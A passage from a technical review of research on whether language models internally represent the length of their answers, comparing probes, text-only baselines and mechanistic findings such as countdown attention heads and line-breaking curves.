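| Counting down | 4.8 / 4.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 | 37.4 / 20.8 |

The per-token probe is more accurate than the prompt-end probe by more than a token in 13 of the 20 cells and less accurate by more than a token in five. In the other two, they are within a token of each other. The per-token probe is more accurate for every model on GSM8K and MATH and for both models on TriviaQA, but only for Mistral on MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts-1k. So the hidden states during the answer usually contain information about length that the probe could not get from the prompt-end state.

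The per-token probe could do better even if the model doesn't revise an estimate as it writes. It trains on hundreds of examples from each answer, while the prompt-end probe trains on one. It can also use signs that the end is near, such as a sentence that states the final result. In the invented model with eight independent sentences, a per-token probe would improve for this reason.

The GSM8K result for Llama is even weaker evidence that the per-token probe learns from the answer in progress. If the fixed estimate started from each problem's true typical length, its error would be about 30 to 35 tokens, the within-prompt spread. This comparison is approximate because the spread weights every problem equally, while the table weights every token equally. The per-token probe's error is 36.6 tokens, which is no better on average. Its advantage over the actual fixed estimate could therefore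 come entirely from better knowledge of the typical length, rather than from how the particular answer is going.

Other comparisons are mixed too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, predicted the length of chatbot answers before and during generation, using a neural-network probe on the model's hidden states. They also built a stronger predictor from speculative decoding, a technique in which a small helper network drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Their predictor estimates length from the helper's internal state. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average errors in tokens were:

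| Predictor | ShareGPT | Alpaca | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe, before the answer | 84.9 | 46.8 | 92.4 |
| Plain probe, during the answer | 90.4 | 51.2 | 48.0 |
| Helper network, before the answer | 80.6 | 46.0 | 70.6 |
| Helper network, during the answer | 67.6 | 39.4 | 38.8 |

Counting down from an initial prediction leaves its error roughly unchanged throughout the answer, so the rows for predictions made beforehand also show about how well counting down would have done. Compared with that baseline, new predictions made by the plain probe during the answer are slightly worse on ShareGPT and Alpaca, but they cut the error by almost half on LMSYS. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, they reduce the error on all three datasets. The helper network improves in every case, but it has its own attention mechanism and many more parameters than a probe, so it may work out the remaining length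 itself. Its success is evidence that the hidden states contain useful clues, but only weak evidence that the main model has already combined them into an estimate.

The text written so far is also enough to improve a prediction. *ELIS* (2025) uses a separate predictor that receives the prompt and, after every 50 tokens, the answer so far. Its error falls with each update. Part of this drop is automatic, because an error measured in tokens tends to shrink as fewer tokens remain. But the partial answer also helps, just as someone who has read half an essay can better judge how much is left without knowing the writer's intentions.

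### The jump at "Wait"

Merzouk and colleagues ran a sharper test by checking how the per-token probe's estimate changed when a model suddenly changed course. They used Qwen3-4B, which sometimes writes "Wait" in the middle of a GSM8K solution, retracts what it has just written and tries again. They chose this smaller model because their stronger ones rarely retract on these problems. They found 55 such "Wait" tokens and checked the change in the estimate at each.

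At each "Wait", the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, and it rose in 95% of cases. Over all tokens, the estimate fell by about one token per step, as it should. The researchers also compared each "Wait" with 100 tokens at similar positions in other answers that the probe had predicted about as accurately. At those tokens, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens on average and rose 48% of the time.

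We would expect this if the model kept an internal estimate and raised it when it discovered a mistake. But the comparison did not hold the token constant. "Wait" also tends to come before a long continuation in the training data, so the probe may have learned to add about 73 tokens whenever the current token is "Wait". A linear probe could do this easily because the current token's identity remains available in the residual stream. Merzouk and colleagues point out this alternative. They also found that a probe on the lowest level, which contains only the current token, predicts remaining length much worse than one on all layers. Token identity therefore can't explain the probe's accuracy in general, but it could still explain the jump at "Wait".

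The estimates around these jumps are also poor. Of the 55 cases, 53 come from the quarter of answers with the largest errors. In one answer, which the researchers picked from among the worst, the probe's estimates for five consecutive tokens were 6, 20, 7, 39 and 71, while about 800 tokens actually remained. At "Wait" the estimate rose to 277. That change was in the right direction, but the sequence does not resemble a steady count of the tokens left.

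A useful next step would be to check whether the size of the jump predicts how much the model writes afterwards. If the probe only detects the word, the jump should be about the same before a correction of 50 tokens as before one of 500. With 55 cases, though, only a strong relationship would be visible.

### The missing long answers

Merzouk and colleagues measured prediction errors only on answers that ended by themselves within 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this excluded between 31% and 37.5% of the answers on OpenThoughts-1k, about 15% of those on MATH and between 4.8% and 14% of those on MMLU-Pro, but no more than 0.5% on GSM8K and the counting tasks. The OpenThoughts-1k results therefore cover only about the shortest two thirds of the model's answers.

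The exclusion probably makes the errors in tokens too small. Even among finished GSM8K answers, the per-token probe was most accurate for those of 130 to 220 tokens, close to the most common length, and had larger errors elsewhere. The effect on the comparison with the baseline is less clear, because the baseline's error would also grow if the long answers were included. If the prompt-end state clearly distinguishes the problems that lead to very long answers, including them would favor the probe. If models overrun mainly because an attempt happens to go wrong halfway, the long answers would add errors that no early prediction could avoid.

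Wen and colleagues allow answers of up to 2,048 tokens, but for Llama-3.1-8B they keep only 30,164 of the 58,674 ShareGPT conversations after generating new answers and removing those that are too long.

Exclusion can also distort the typical response length for a single prompt. Suppose the model solves a problem in 700 tokens half the time and runs to 1,500 tokens the other half. Merzouk and colleagues' data would include only the short attempts, so a probe that predicted 700 tokens would get a perfect score on this problem, even though half of the model's attempts are more than twice that long.

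## Does the probe read a length estimate or only the kind of question asked?

A probe could predict an answer's length by recognising the topic, difficulty or requested format and learning the typical length for each, even if the model has no length estimate. On school-level maths problems, a simple predictor that uses only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieves half the improvement of a probe on the hidden state. The other half could come from a length estimate or from the model's representation of how hard the problem is, and Merzouk and colleagues' controls can't distinguish between the two.

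### Why a linear probe doesn't rule this out

Suppose the hidden state contains one vector for the type of question and another for everything else:

$$h = u_k + v$$

Here $u_k$ is the vector for type $k$, and answers to that type have a typical length of $m_k$ tokens. A linear probe predicts the typical length of every type if its weights satisfy

$$w \cdot u_k + b = m_k, \qquad w \cdot v \approx 0$$

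Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so such weights are easy to find for a moderate number of types. The model only has to represent the type, because the probe learns which length goes with each one.

A linear probe can add up a typical number of tokens for each feature, such as 80 for a hard problem and 120 for a request for step-by-step reasoning. This counts against the argument by Merzouk and colleagues that a linear probe is too simple to compute its target from weak features.

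To form a real length estimate, the model would have to do this addition itself. The same change in its hidden state would then represent 100 more tokens, whether they came from a harder problem or a more elaborate format.

### What the words of the prompt reveal

Merzouk and colleagues tested how well they could predict the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on GSM8K without the hidden state. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, using the prompt's length in tokens, characters and words, and its count of each word in a 5,000-term vocabulary, with rarer words weighted more heavily.

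| Predictor | Error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Prompt length only | 52.4 |
| Word counts only | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and word counts | 50.5 |
| Probe on the prompt-end state | 42.3 |

The regression on prompt length and word counts lowers the error by 8.2 tokens, half of the probe's 16.4. Either input alone lowers it by more than 6 tokens, so the two mostly carry the same information. After the same approximate correction for random sampling as before, the regression misses a problem's typical length by about 37 tokens, compared with 24 for the probe and 47 for the baseline, which is a little under half of the probe's improvement.

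GSM8K is a fairly strict test because its problems are all school-level maths and the model gets the same instruction to solve each one step by step. A probe therefore can't do well on it just by distinguishing maths from trivia. But the problems still differ in difficulty, which word counts capture poorly.

In one GSM8K problem, three houses need a total of 250 cases of shingles. The first needs half as many as the second, and the third needs twice as many as the first. Finding the third house's share requires setting up an equation for the total. If the second house alone needed 250 cases, you could just halve that number and double it again. The two versions would contain almost the same words, so the regression would predict almost the same length for both, although the original takes more work to solve.

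A model that is about to solve the problem may well represent this difference, and the probe could convert it into a token count. Adding the number of steps in GSM8K's worked solutions to the regression would test this. If the regression's error then fell to about 42 tokens, difficulty could account for the probe's entire advantage.

### Comparisons from the scheduling of requests

Engineers who schedule requests on servers have tried several ways of predicting answer length. In 2023, Zangwei Zheng and colleagues prompted the model to estimate how long its answer would be, and a system called S³ used a small, separate text encoder to sort requests into length ranges. In 2024, Haoran Qiu and colleagues also used a separate model, which reads only the prompt. Later that year, Rana Shahout and colleagues introduced TRAIL, which predicts length from the main model's hidden states and updates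 the prediction as the model generates its answer. Using the hidden states avoids running a second language model for every request.

Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, extended this approach by using a small neural network to combine hidden states from eight layers. They predicted the remaining length at each token of three models' answers to 1,000 Alpaca prompts. The average error was about 9 tokens for Gemma-7B, 14 for Mistral-7B and 25 for Llama-3-8B. They concluded that models implicitly track how much is left to write.

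Piotrowski and colleagues report neither a constant-median nor a text-only baseline, so these errors are hard to interpret. Most of Llama's answers had at most 150 tokens. If every answer had exactly 100 tokens, always guessing that 50 remain would also give an average error of 25.

Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained S³ and a probe on the last prompt token's state to predict the median length of 16 answers to each prompt. The cells give the errors of the constant-median baseline, S³ and the probe, in that order.

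| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 59.6 / 41.6 / 35.1 | 32.1 / 24.4 / 24.5 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 56.4 / 57.3 / 36.6 | 37.8 / 41.3 / 35.7 |
| Long prompts (LongBench) | 146.1 / 72.2 / 57.7 | 95.7 / 50.0 / 41.0 |
| Chat (LMSYS) | 264.9 / 185.8 / 127.5 | 213.3 / 142.3 / 95.0 |

The text-only predictor, S³, achieves a large share of the probe's improvement over the baseline: 84% on long prompts for both models, and 58% to 60% on chat. On maths, it achieves 74% for Qwen and matches the probe for Llama. Llama's hidden state can still add information, because another of Wang and colleagues' probes on the same state reached a lower error of 20.3 tokens. S³ achieves 65% of that probe's improvement. This is a larger share than the word counts achieved in Merzouk and colleagues' experiment, although the models and training methods also differ.

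On coding, the probe does better than the baseline and S³ does worse. But the coding task has only 374 training prompts, and a small text encoder has to learn what makes a program long from those alone. The probe starts from the hidden states of a model that can already write code. Its advantage could come from hidden states that represent the question better, without any information about how long the model's own answer will be.

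A fairer comparison would use another large model instead of a small encoder. One could give Llama and Qwen the same prompts, then train probes on each model's hidden states to predict both models' answer lengths. If Llama's states predicted Qwen's lengths as well as Qwen's own states did, and vice versa, the probes would probably be reading properties of the question. If each model's states predicted its own lengths better than the other model's states did, they would contain information specific to that model's answers.

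One existing result comes close to this test. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* reports errors of 87 tokens for GPT-4's answers and 68 for Claude-2's, compared with 96 and 77 for the best text-only predictors and 117 and 102 for TRAIL. GPT-4 and Claude-2 are closed, so the hidden states presumably came from a different model that had not written the answers. If so, they can't have contained GPT-4's or Claude-2's length plan, yet one method still used them to predict length slightly better than the text-only predictors did. The comparison has no constant-median baseline, so we can't tell how much any of these methods improves on always guessing the median length.

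### What the shuffled labels rule out

With more than 130,000 weights, a probe might score well because it can fit almost any set of numbers. To test this on Llama's GSM8K answers, Merzouk and colleagues trained two probes on deliberately wrong targets. One was trained on remaining lengths shuffled across a batch of eight answers, and the other on each answer's own remaining lengths in random order. They scored both probes against the true values.

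The probes trained on shuffled targets had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, close to the 70.2 of a baseline that always predicts the median. A probe trained on the correct targets in the same run had an error of 34.5 tokens. This probe's accuracy therefore depends on a real relationship between hidden states and remaining length, not only on the probe's flexibility.

This doesn't answer the objection about question types. If the correctly trained probe had only learned that hard problems get long answers, shuffling across answers would have destroyed that relationship too, and the test would have given the same result.

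These probes also make a new prediction at every token of the answer, whereas the objection concerns the state at the end of the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues note that 67.6 tokens is about the error from always predicting the average remaining length of the given answer. If an answer has $T$ tokens, this guess is about $T/2$ and its average error is about $T/4$. So even someone who knew the exact length of every answer, but not how much the model had already written, would barely beat the baseline. The correctly trained probe gets most of its advantage from tracking progress through the answer, which is little evidence of what the model knew at the start.

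### Do the probes work on other kinds of question?

A probe that has only learned the typical lengths in one dataset should fail on a dataset where those lengths differ. Merzouk and colleagues therefore trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, comparing each with a baseline that always predicts the new dataset's median length. Probes trained on natural-language questions beat this baseline in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28. In both cases, the probe was trained on counting up and tested on counting down.

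The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as a fraction of the baseline's error, so a value below 1 beats the baseline. The rows are the training datasets and the columns are the test datasets.

| | Counting up | Counting down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Counting down | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| GSM8K | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
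| MMLU-Pro | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

These probes, too, read the hidden states during the answer, so the results don't directly test the prompt-end estimate. (Dong and colleagues did test prompt-based predictions on a second collection, where most of the reduction in error disappeared.)

Merzouk and colleagues suggest an explanation for the asymmetry. In the counting tasks, length depends on a single number in the prompt, so a probe can use any part of the hidden state that reflects this number, even if that part is unrelated to length in other tasks. A probe trained on natural-language questions has to find something that works across many kinds of prompt. If this is right, the failure of the counting probes doesn't show that the model lacks a general length estimate.

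The natural-language probes beat the baseline in 10 of 18 cases on the counting tasks, and nine of those 10 were for Llama and Olmo. This looks more impressive because a list of numbers has little in common with an answer to a maths problem, but the probes could manage it by reading only how much the model has already written.

The counting answers of these two models are spread about evenly between 0 and 600 tokens. After $t$ tokens, the remaining length could be anything from 0 to $600 - t$. The best guess is the middle of this range, with an average error of $(600-t)/4$. Averaged over all tokens of all answers, this comes to

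$$\int_0^{600} \frac{2(600-t)}{600^2} \cdot \frac{600-t}{4}\, dt = \frac{600}{6} = 100$$

where the first factor reflects that more answers reach an early position than a late one. The same assumptions give an error of 117 tokens for the constant-median baseline, almost exactly what Merzouk and colleagues measured.

The natural-language probes for Llama and Olmo all had errors of at least 100.4 tokens on both counting tasks. The transferred probes' success doesn't require information about the endpoint. They may still contain some, since a probe trained on other data is unlikely to make the best possible use of position.

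Transfer between natural-language datasets succeeded in 19 of 26 cases, sometimes with larger improvements. For Llama, a probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k had an error of 133 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for the baseline and 122 for a probe trained on MMLU-Pro itself. So the probe learned something that applies to more than one dataset. This might be a general length estimate, but the answers probably also share signs of progress that a probe can detect, because the researchers used system prompts to instruct the model to solve problems step by step on all these datasets.

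### When the length of the answer follows the length of the question

Some tasks make length easy to predict for a trivial reason. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found examples in two models that reason before they answer, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained to reason on their twelve tasks. Their probe predicted the total length of the reasoning from the hidden states of its first tokens, so the results apply to ordinary models only by analogy.

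The predictions were unreliable on most tasks but correlated strongly with the actual length on two of them, Parity and Subsum. In Parity, the model sees between 5 and 100 digits and must determine whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times. It typically goes through the digits one by one, so a sequence twice as long takes about twice as much reasoning. In Subsum, it works through a list of numbers similarly. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the strong correlations to the length of the input rather than to planning.

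They contrast Parity with a task called Cycle, in which the model sees a list of one-way connections between points and has to determine whether a path leads from one given point to another. The amount of reasoning depends on how many connections the model has to follow, which is not obvious from the length of the list. On Cycle, the probe did not show the strong correlation it showed on Parity.

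The length of the list is a useful clue in Cycle too, though a weaker one than in Parity, so the contrast between the tasks is less clean than it seems. In half of the prompts, all $n$ connections form a single loop, and the path between two random points has anywhere from 1 to $n-1$ steps. In the other half, they form two equal loops with one of the two points in each, so the model has to follow all $n/2$ connections of one loop to confirm that no path exists. The average is $n/2$ connections in both cases. For lists of 4 to 100 connections, this implies a correlation of about 0.77 between list length and the number of connections followed.

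The weak results on the other tasks fit the objection better than the strong ones do. Xu and colleagues trained each probe on all tasks but looked at its predictions within each task, where recognising the task doesn't help. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the predictions were unreliable. However, they trained the probes on hidden states sampled throughout the reasoning, so few of the training examples came from its start. A probe trained only on the first tokens might have done better.

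### A test with matched prompts

A more decisive test would use pairs of prompts that match in topic, difficulty and format but typically get answers of different lengths, such as "List the months of the year" and "List the seasons of the year". The first answer has twelve items and the second has four, but neither prompt states the number. A probe that has only learned the typical length of easy lists would predict about the same length for both.

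The test pairs would have to cover subjects that don't appear in the training data, since otherwise the probe could learn that the word "months" goes with longer answers. The two prompts in each pair should also have about the same number of words. The score would be the share of pairs in which the probe identifies the prompt with the longer answer. Guessing would score 50% on average and, with 200 pairs, would rarely score above 57%.

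Researchers could run a similar test on GSM8K by pairing problems whose worked solutions have the same number of steps. They would need to sample enough answers to be sure that the typical lengths differ. Llama-3.1-8B has a within-prompt spread of about 35 tokens, so the median of 16 answers would still be uncertain by about 14 tokens, and the medians in a pair should be at least 50 tokens apart. They should also confirm each difference with newly sampled answers, because pairs selected for their large differences are more likely to include differences that are large by chance.

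A score near 50% would suggest that the probe only reads the kind of question. A clearly higher score would show that the prompt-end state contains more specific information about the coming answer, though not necessarily its length in tokens. With the months and seasons, for example, the probe might be reading the number of items. To distinguish item count from token length, one could add pairs whose answers have the same number of items but in which one answer's items are much longer, such as the titles of a series of novels and the names of its main characters.

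## What does a model store when its prompt sets a length?

When a prompt asks for a ten-word sentence, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct stores the target length at the words that state it, and uses it from there while writing. Three attention heads, which move information between tokens, compare the stored target with the current position in the sentence. The same heads respond when a prompt only implies a length, for example by listing strings of equal length. The evidence covers short stretches of text with a known target, and no test shows that these heads determine when an ordinary chat answer ends.

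### Accuracy on short targets

Instruction-tuned models are good at meeting a target of a few words. *How Instruction-Tuning Imparts Length Control* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 3 to 9 words in English and Italian. The tuned model received requests such as "Generate a sentence using exactly 5 words", while the base model continued openings such as "This is a sentence with 5 words:". The errors in the table are the number of words written minus the target.

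| Model and language | Mean error | Standard deviation | Middle half of errors | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, English | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0 to 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Tuned, Italian | −0.08 | 3.12 | −1 to 0 | −3 to 29 |
| Base, English | 34.8 | 9.45 | 30 to 42 | 4 to 50 |
| Base, Italian | 27.3 | 8.79 | 21 to 33 | 4 to 51 |

In English, the tuned model was never off by more than one word, so the mean and standard deviation determine how often it was right. If $p_s$ is the share of texts that are one word too short and $p_l$ the share that are one word too long, then

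$$p_l - p_s = -0.07, \qquad p_l + p_s = 0.32^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 0.107$$

The model wrote exactly the right number of words about 89% of the time, one too few 9% of the time, and one too many 2% of the time. It did best with targets of 4 and 5 words. With the prompt "Write a text with exactly N words", its error grew as N increased.

The base model may overshoot by a lot because it normally continues with another sentence after finishing one, and every extra word adds to the error. The large overshoot therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to count.

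Rocchetti and Ferrara also tried to find the layers responsible for the difference. They measured how much each layer directly raises the score of each token that the model writes, a quantity called direct logit attribution. They then averaged this over the $K$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i \, \text{DLA}_i$$

The sign $s_i$ is $+1$ while the text is within the word limit and $-1$ once it is over. In the instruction-tuned model, the scores for attention were clearly positive from about layer 24 of 32 and rose towards the last layers. In the base model, the scores in the later layers were mostly low or negative. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning specialises the later layers for length control.

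This metric could show the same contrast even if no layer had specialised. Suppose a layer has nothing to do with length and adds 50 to the score of every token the model writes. If the tuned model correctly writes six words, every sign is positive and the layer scores 50. If the base model writes 41 words instead of six, with one token per word, the layer scores

$$50 \times \frac{6 - 35}{41} \approx -35$$

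The layer would seem to help one model and harm the other, although it does the same thing in both. Direct attribution also misses any head whose output affects the text only through later layers, so it tends to favour late layers. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of summarisation, instead points to attention in the lower layers. Rocchetti and Ferrara themselves suggest using interventions to determine which parts matter.

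### Following the number through the model

In July 2026, three researchers reported an experiment of this kind on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and called the mechanism they found a "countdown subcircuit". One of their prompts is "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". A correct answer would be "The young astronomer found a distant comet with her telescope." Because the prompt sets the last word, it is easy to see where the model plans to end the sentence.

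To write a sentence with a set number of words, the model needs the target length and some record of how many words it has already written. Activation patching can show where the model stores the target. This method replaces the hidden state at one token, in one layer, with the corresponding state from a prompt that differs only in asking for, say, six words. If the model then finishes after six words, the inserted state contained the target and the model used it.

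The important token turns out to be "-word", which comes straight after the number. The effect of patching it depends on the layer:

- **Before about layer 4**, the target has not yet reached this token. A patch has nothing to transfer, and attention can still bring in the original 10 afterwards.
- **From about layer 4 to layer 18**, the state at "-word" contains the target, so a patch can substitute a different one.
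- **After layer 18**, the model no longer uses the target from this token, so a patch comes too late.

The model has 80 layers, so it makes this comparison in roughly the first quarter of its computation for each new word.

At layer 18, the three heads attend from the word in progress back to "-word". An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head brings in from that token. The key at "-word" depends on the target, and the query depends on the position in the sentence.

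The researchers averaged the keys for each target length and the queries for each position, then measured how closely they aligned. For two of the heads, alignment was strongest when position and target were about equal, so these heads attend most strongly to "-word" as the sentence reaches its required length. The third head's alignment peaks somewhat earlier in the sentence. The three heads' combined output reflects how many words are left, so it differs between "comet" in the example, with three words to go, and "her", with one.

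Besides counting down, the model has to choose words that make "telescope" grammatical in the tenth position, and the three heads do not explain how it does that.

### Lengths that the prompt only implies

A prompt can also set a length by example. Suppose it lists several DNA sequences of equal length and the model has to continue the list. The prompt doesn't state the length, but the next sequence should clearly be as long as the others.

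Because attention runs only backwards, no token inside a sequence can contain information about where that sequence ends. The first token that can is the closing delimiter, the character that marks the end, and the researchers found the implied length there. When they replaced the delimiter's state with one for a different length, the model ended the next string at a different point.

They also compared how the model handles stated and implied lengths and found a close match, with an $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. A list of strings contains no number to copy, so the model has to measure the length itself. It then stores the result in a form that the same heads can use. The result for stated targets alone would leave open whether the state at "-word" contains only a copy of the number 10, the same doubt that arose about the counting tasks of Merzouk and colleagues.

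The researchers got the idea for this task by searching ordinary text for places where the heads seem to count down. For a given distance $d$ from the end of a sentence, they computed

$$v_d = \text{mean}(a \mid d \text{ words left}) - \text{mean}(a \mid \text{any other distance})$$

where $a$ is the output of attention in layer 18. They then looked for tokens whose layer-18 output pointed strongly in the direction $v_d$, in 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and in 5,000 chatbot conversations.

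Besides DNA sequences, the search found the last tokens of SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters, and of table cells padded to equal width. It also found the ends of tweets quoted in news articles. Nothing in the text labels these as tweets, so the model has to recognise them as tweets before it can use the usual limit of 280 characters.

In one of the chatbot conversations, the user had not set a length, but the response stated how many coin tosses it would list, and Llama's heads counted down to that number. A model could therefore set its own target by writing it down. But Llama was only reading this conversation, so the example shows that it tracks such a target in existing text, not that it uses one to end its own answer.

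The researchers hand-picked these examples from tokens with strong activations. The examples show the range of texts in which the heads are active, but not how often the heads are active in text that has no fixed length.

### Breaking lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a very similar mechanism to break lines in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or scanned articles. A newline token ends each line of this text, just as the end-of-sequence token ends a response. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out the line-breaking mechanism in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025.

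The input was ordinary prose with each line broken at the last word boundary before a fixed line width of $k$ characters, with $k$ ranging from 15 to 150. The model had to infer $k$ from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more including the space, and the model correctly predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model writes it on the same line.

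To get this right, the model needs a count of the characters already in the line. Its input is tokens, which vary in length, so counting them is not enough. Several heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token. They then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

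The model stores the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens, much as Llama stores the length of a string at its closing delimiter. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the number of characters in the current line so far. Their output represents how many characters are left, and later layers compare that with the length of the likely next word.

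### How a head compares two lengths

An attention head compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a poor way to compare two numbers if the model stores each number as a distance along a straight line. For a count $i$ and a width $k$, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, so it would keep growing as the line of text filled up, with no distinct change as $i$ approached $k$.

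A curve solves this problem. In the simplest case, the model could represent each count as a point on a circle. The head rotates the point for the width back by a small offset $\varepsilon$ before comparing it with the point for the count:

$$u_i = (\cos \alpha i,\ \sin \alpha i), \qquad v_k = (\cos \alpha (k-\varepsilon),\ \sin \alpha (k-\varepsilon))$$

$$u_i \cdot v_k = \cos \alpha (k - i - \varepsilon)$$

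As long as the circle is large enough to avoid repeats, this product peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. One head can therefore detect that a line is about to end, whether it is 40 or 140 characters wide.

The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more complicated than a circle. It winds through a six-dimensional part of the residual stream, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart, but the comparison works the same way. Before a boundary head transforms them, the count and width vectors are weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width.

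A single boundary head can't distinguish between some distances. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore combines the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which separates all the distances that matter.

In Llama's countdown heads, the keys for target lengths and the queries for positions also form two aligned curves. As in Claude, their similarity falls and then rises slightly as position and target move further apart. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern is expected when a model packs a long curve into a few dimensions. The resemblance suggests that the two models learned the same solution, although the studies share two authors and so are not fully independent.

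*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) independently replicated part of the finding in several open models, using web text with lines of 150 characters. Linear probes recovered the position in the line fairly well from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with an $R^2$ between 0.79 and 0.87, and the states for successive positions formed smooth curves. GPT-2 reached only 0.36 and was poor at breaking lines. Its largest version predicted the newline correctly 20% of the time, compared with 64% for the smaller Pythia-410m, so model size alone doesn't explain the skill. T-Tech used only one line width and did not intervene on the models. The results therefore support the finding that models represent position along a curve, but do not test how a model compares that position with a target.

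### Does Claude use the curves?

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the count at the end of the aluminum example. They subtracted the average hidden state for 42 characters and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Applying this change at the last two tokens in three early layers altered the model's prediction of a newline, even when the change was limited to the six dimensions that contain the curve. Removing those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where a newline should come next, but hardly changed them elsewhere. Directly changing the number of remaining characters also affected whether the model broke the line.

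The researchers used this mechanism to create a kind of optical illusion. The string "@@" appears in listings of code changes, where it can mark a new place to start counting. When they inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, attention heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a much smaller effect.

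These experiments vary the count while keeping the topic and wording of the text almost the same, and the place where the line ends changes with the count. The length probes in earlier sections don't provide this evidence.

Gurnee and colleagues' results also show that a linear probe can mislead researchers about the form of a representation. A linear probe recovers the character count from Claude with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the model stores the count on a curve. The team first tried simple probes and patching, and made little progress. They were probing for a mixture of position and line width, and did not expect the model to store the width only on the newline tokens.

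### A target can stay in the prompt

The target at "-word" fits most of the definition of a length plan because it exists before the response and helps determine where the sentence ends. But the user chose the length, so the target doesn't show that the model can choose one itself.

A target can control the length of a response without first passing through the model's state at the end of the prompt. The model can instead attend to the target in the prompt each time it generates a word. Most of the models in Ma and Rui's experiments did much the same with the rhyme word. A probe on the first generated token, such as the one in *LARFT*, can't show where the model keeps the target.

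The model's state at the end of the prompt may still contain a copy of the length. When Llama-3.1-8B had to count up to a given number, Merzouk and colleagues' probe could partly decode the endpoint from that state. But the model might never use this copy if it can attend to the number in the prompt. With a list of strings, the prompt may end with the closing delimiter that stores the length, so the two locations can be the same.

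### From ten words to an ordinary answer

Most chat prompts state no length, so no token like "-word" contains a target. The countdown heads could still help end the response if the model computed a length itself and stored it somewhere in the prompt, but nobody has shown that this happens.

The heads compare position and target closely enough to end a sentence at a particular word, and Claude's boundary heads work within a few characters of the end of a line. An ordinary answer doesn't seem to have such a precise target. When Llama-3.1-8B solves the same maths problem repeatedly, the lengths of its answers typically differ from the median by about 35 tokens. If the model were counting down tokens to one fixed endpoint, the lengths should vary less, unless its count became very inaccurate over a few hundred tokens or its target changed between attempts.

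The heads might matter more for parts of an answer. Once a model has written "Here are three reasons", that text sets a target of three items, much like the announced number of coin tosses. Counting down the items would affect the answer's length without fixing its number of tokens.

One could test this by disabling the three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct while it answers ordinary questions. Researchers would replace each head's output with its average, sample several answers per prompt, and compare their lengths with those of the intact model's answers. Disabling three other heads in the same layer would show how much length changes when any three heads are disabled. Some prompts should also request ten-word sentences, to confirm that the intervention disrupts the countdown.

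If the ten-word sentences went wrong but ordinary answers kept their usual lengths, these heads would probably not be the ones that end ordinary answers. Other heads might still do a similar job, since Claude has several groups of boundary heads in different layers. If the ordinary answers changed too, one would need to check whether Claude had lost an overall endpoint or only the ability to finish a numbered list.

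## Why do models misjudge lengths that their activations encode?

When asked how long its answer will be, an instruction-tuned model is usually far less accurate than a probe on its hidden states. Much of this gap probably arises because the probe is trained on thousands of measured answers to convert hidden states into a token count, while the model has had no such training. After researchers trained one model to state the lengths of its answers, its estimates were slightly better than a probe's. Models also miss the lengths that users request, partly because they don't accurately track how much they have written. Further training can cut this error by half or more, but there is no good evidence that it does so by improving the model's length plan.

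### Asking for an estimate

Dong and colleagues tested models' estimates of their own response lengths on UltraChat, the dataset they had used for their length probes. They told the tuned models to estimate the answer's length in tokens and then give the answer. The base models saw a few examples with the correct lengths filled in. The base models' estimates had a Spearman correlation of almost zero with the actual lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better. The probes had reached correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for the tuned models.

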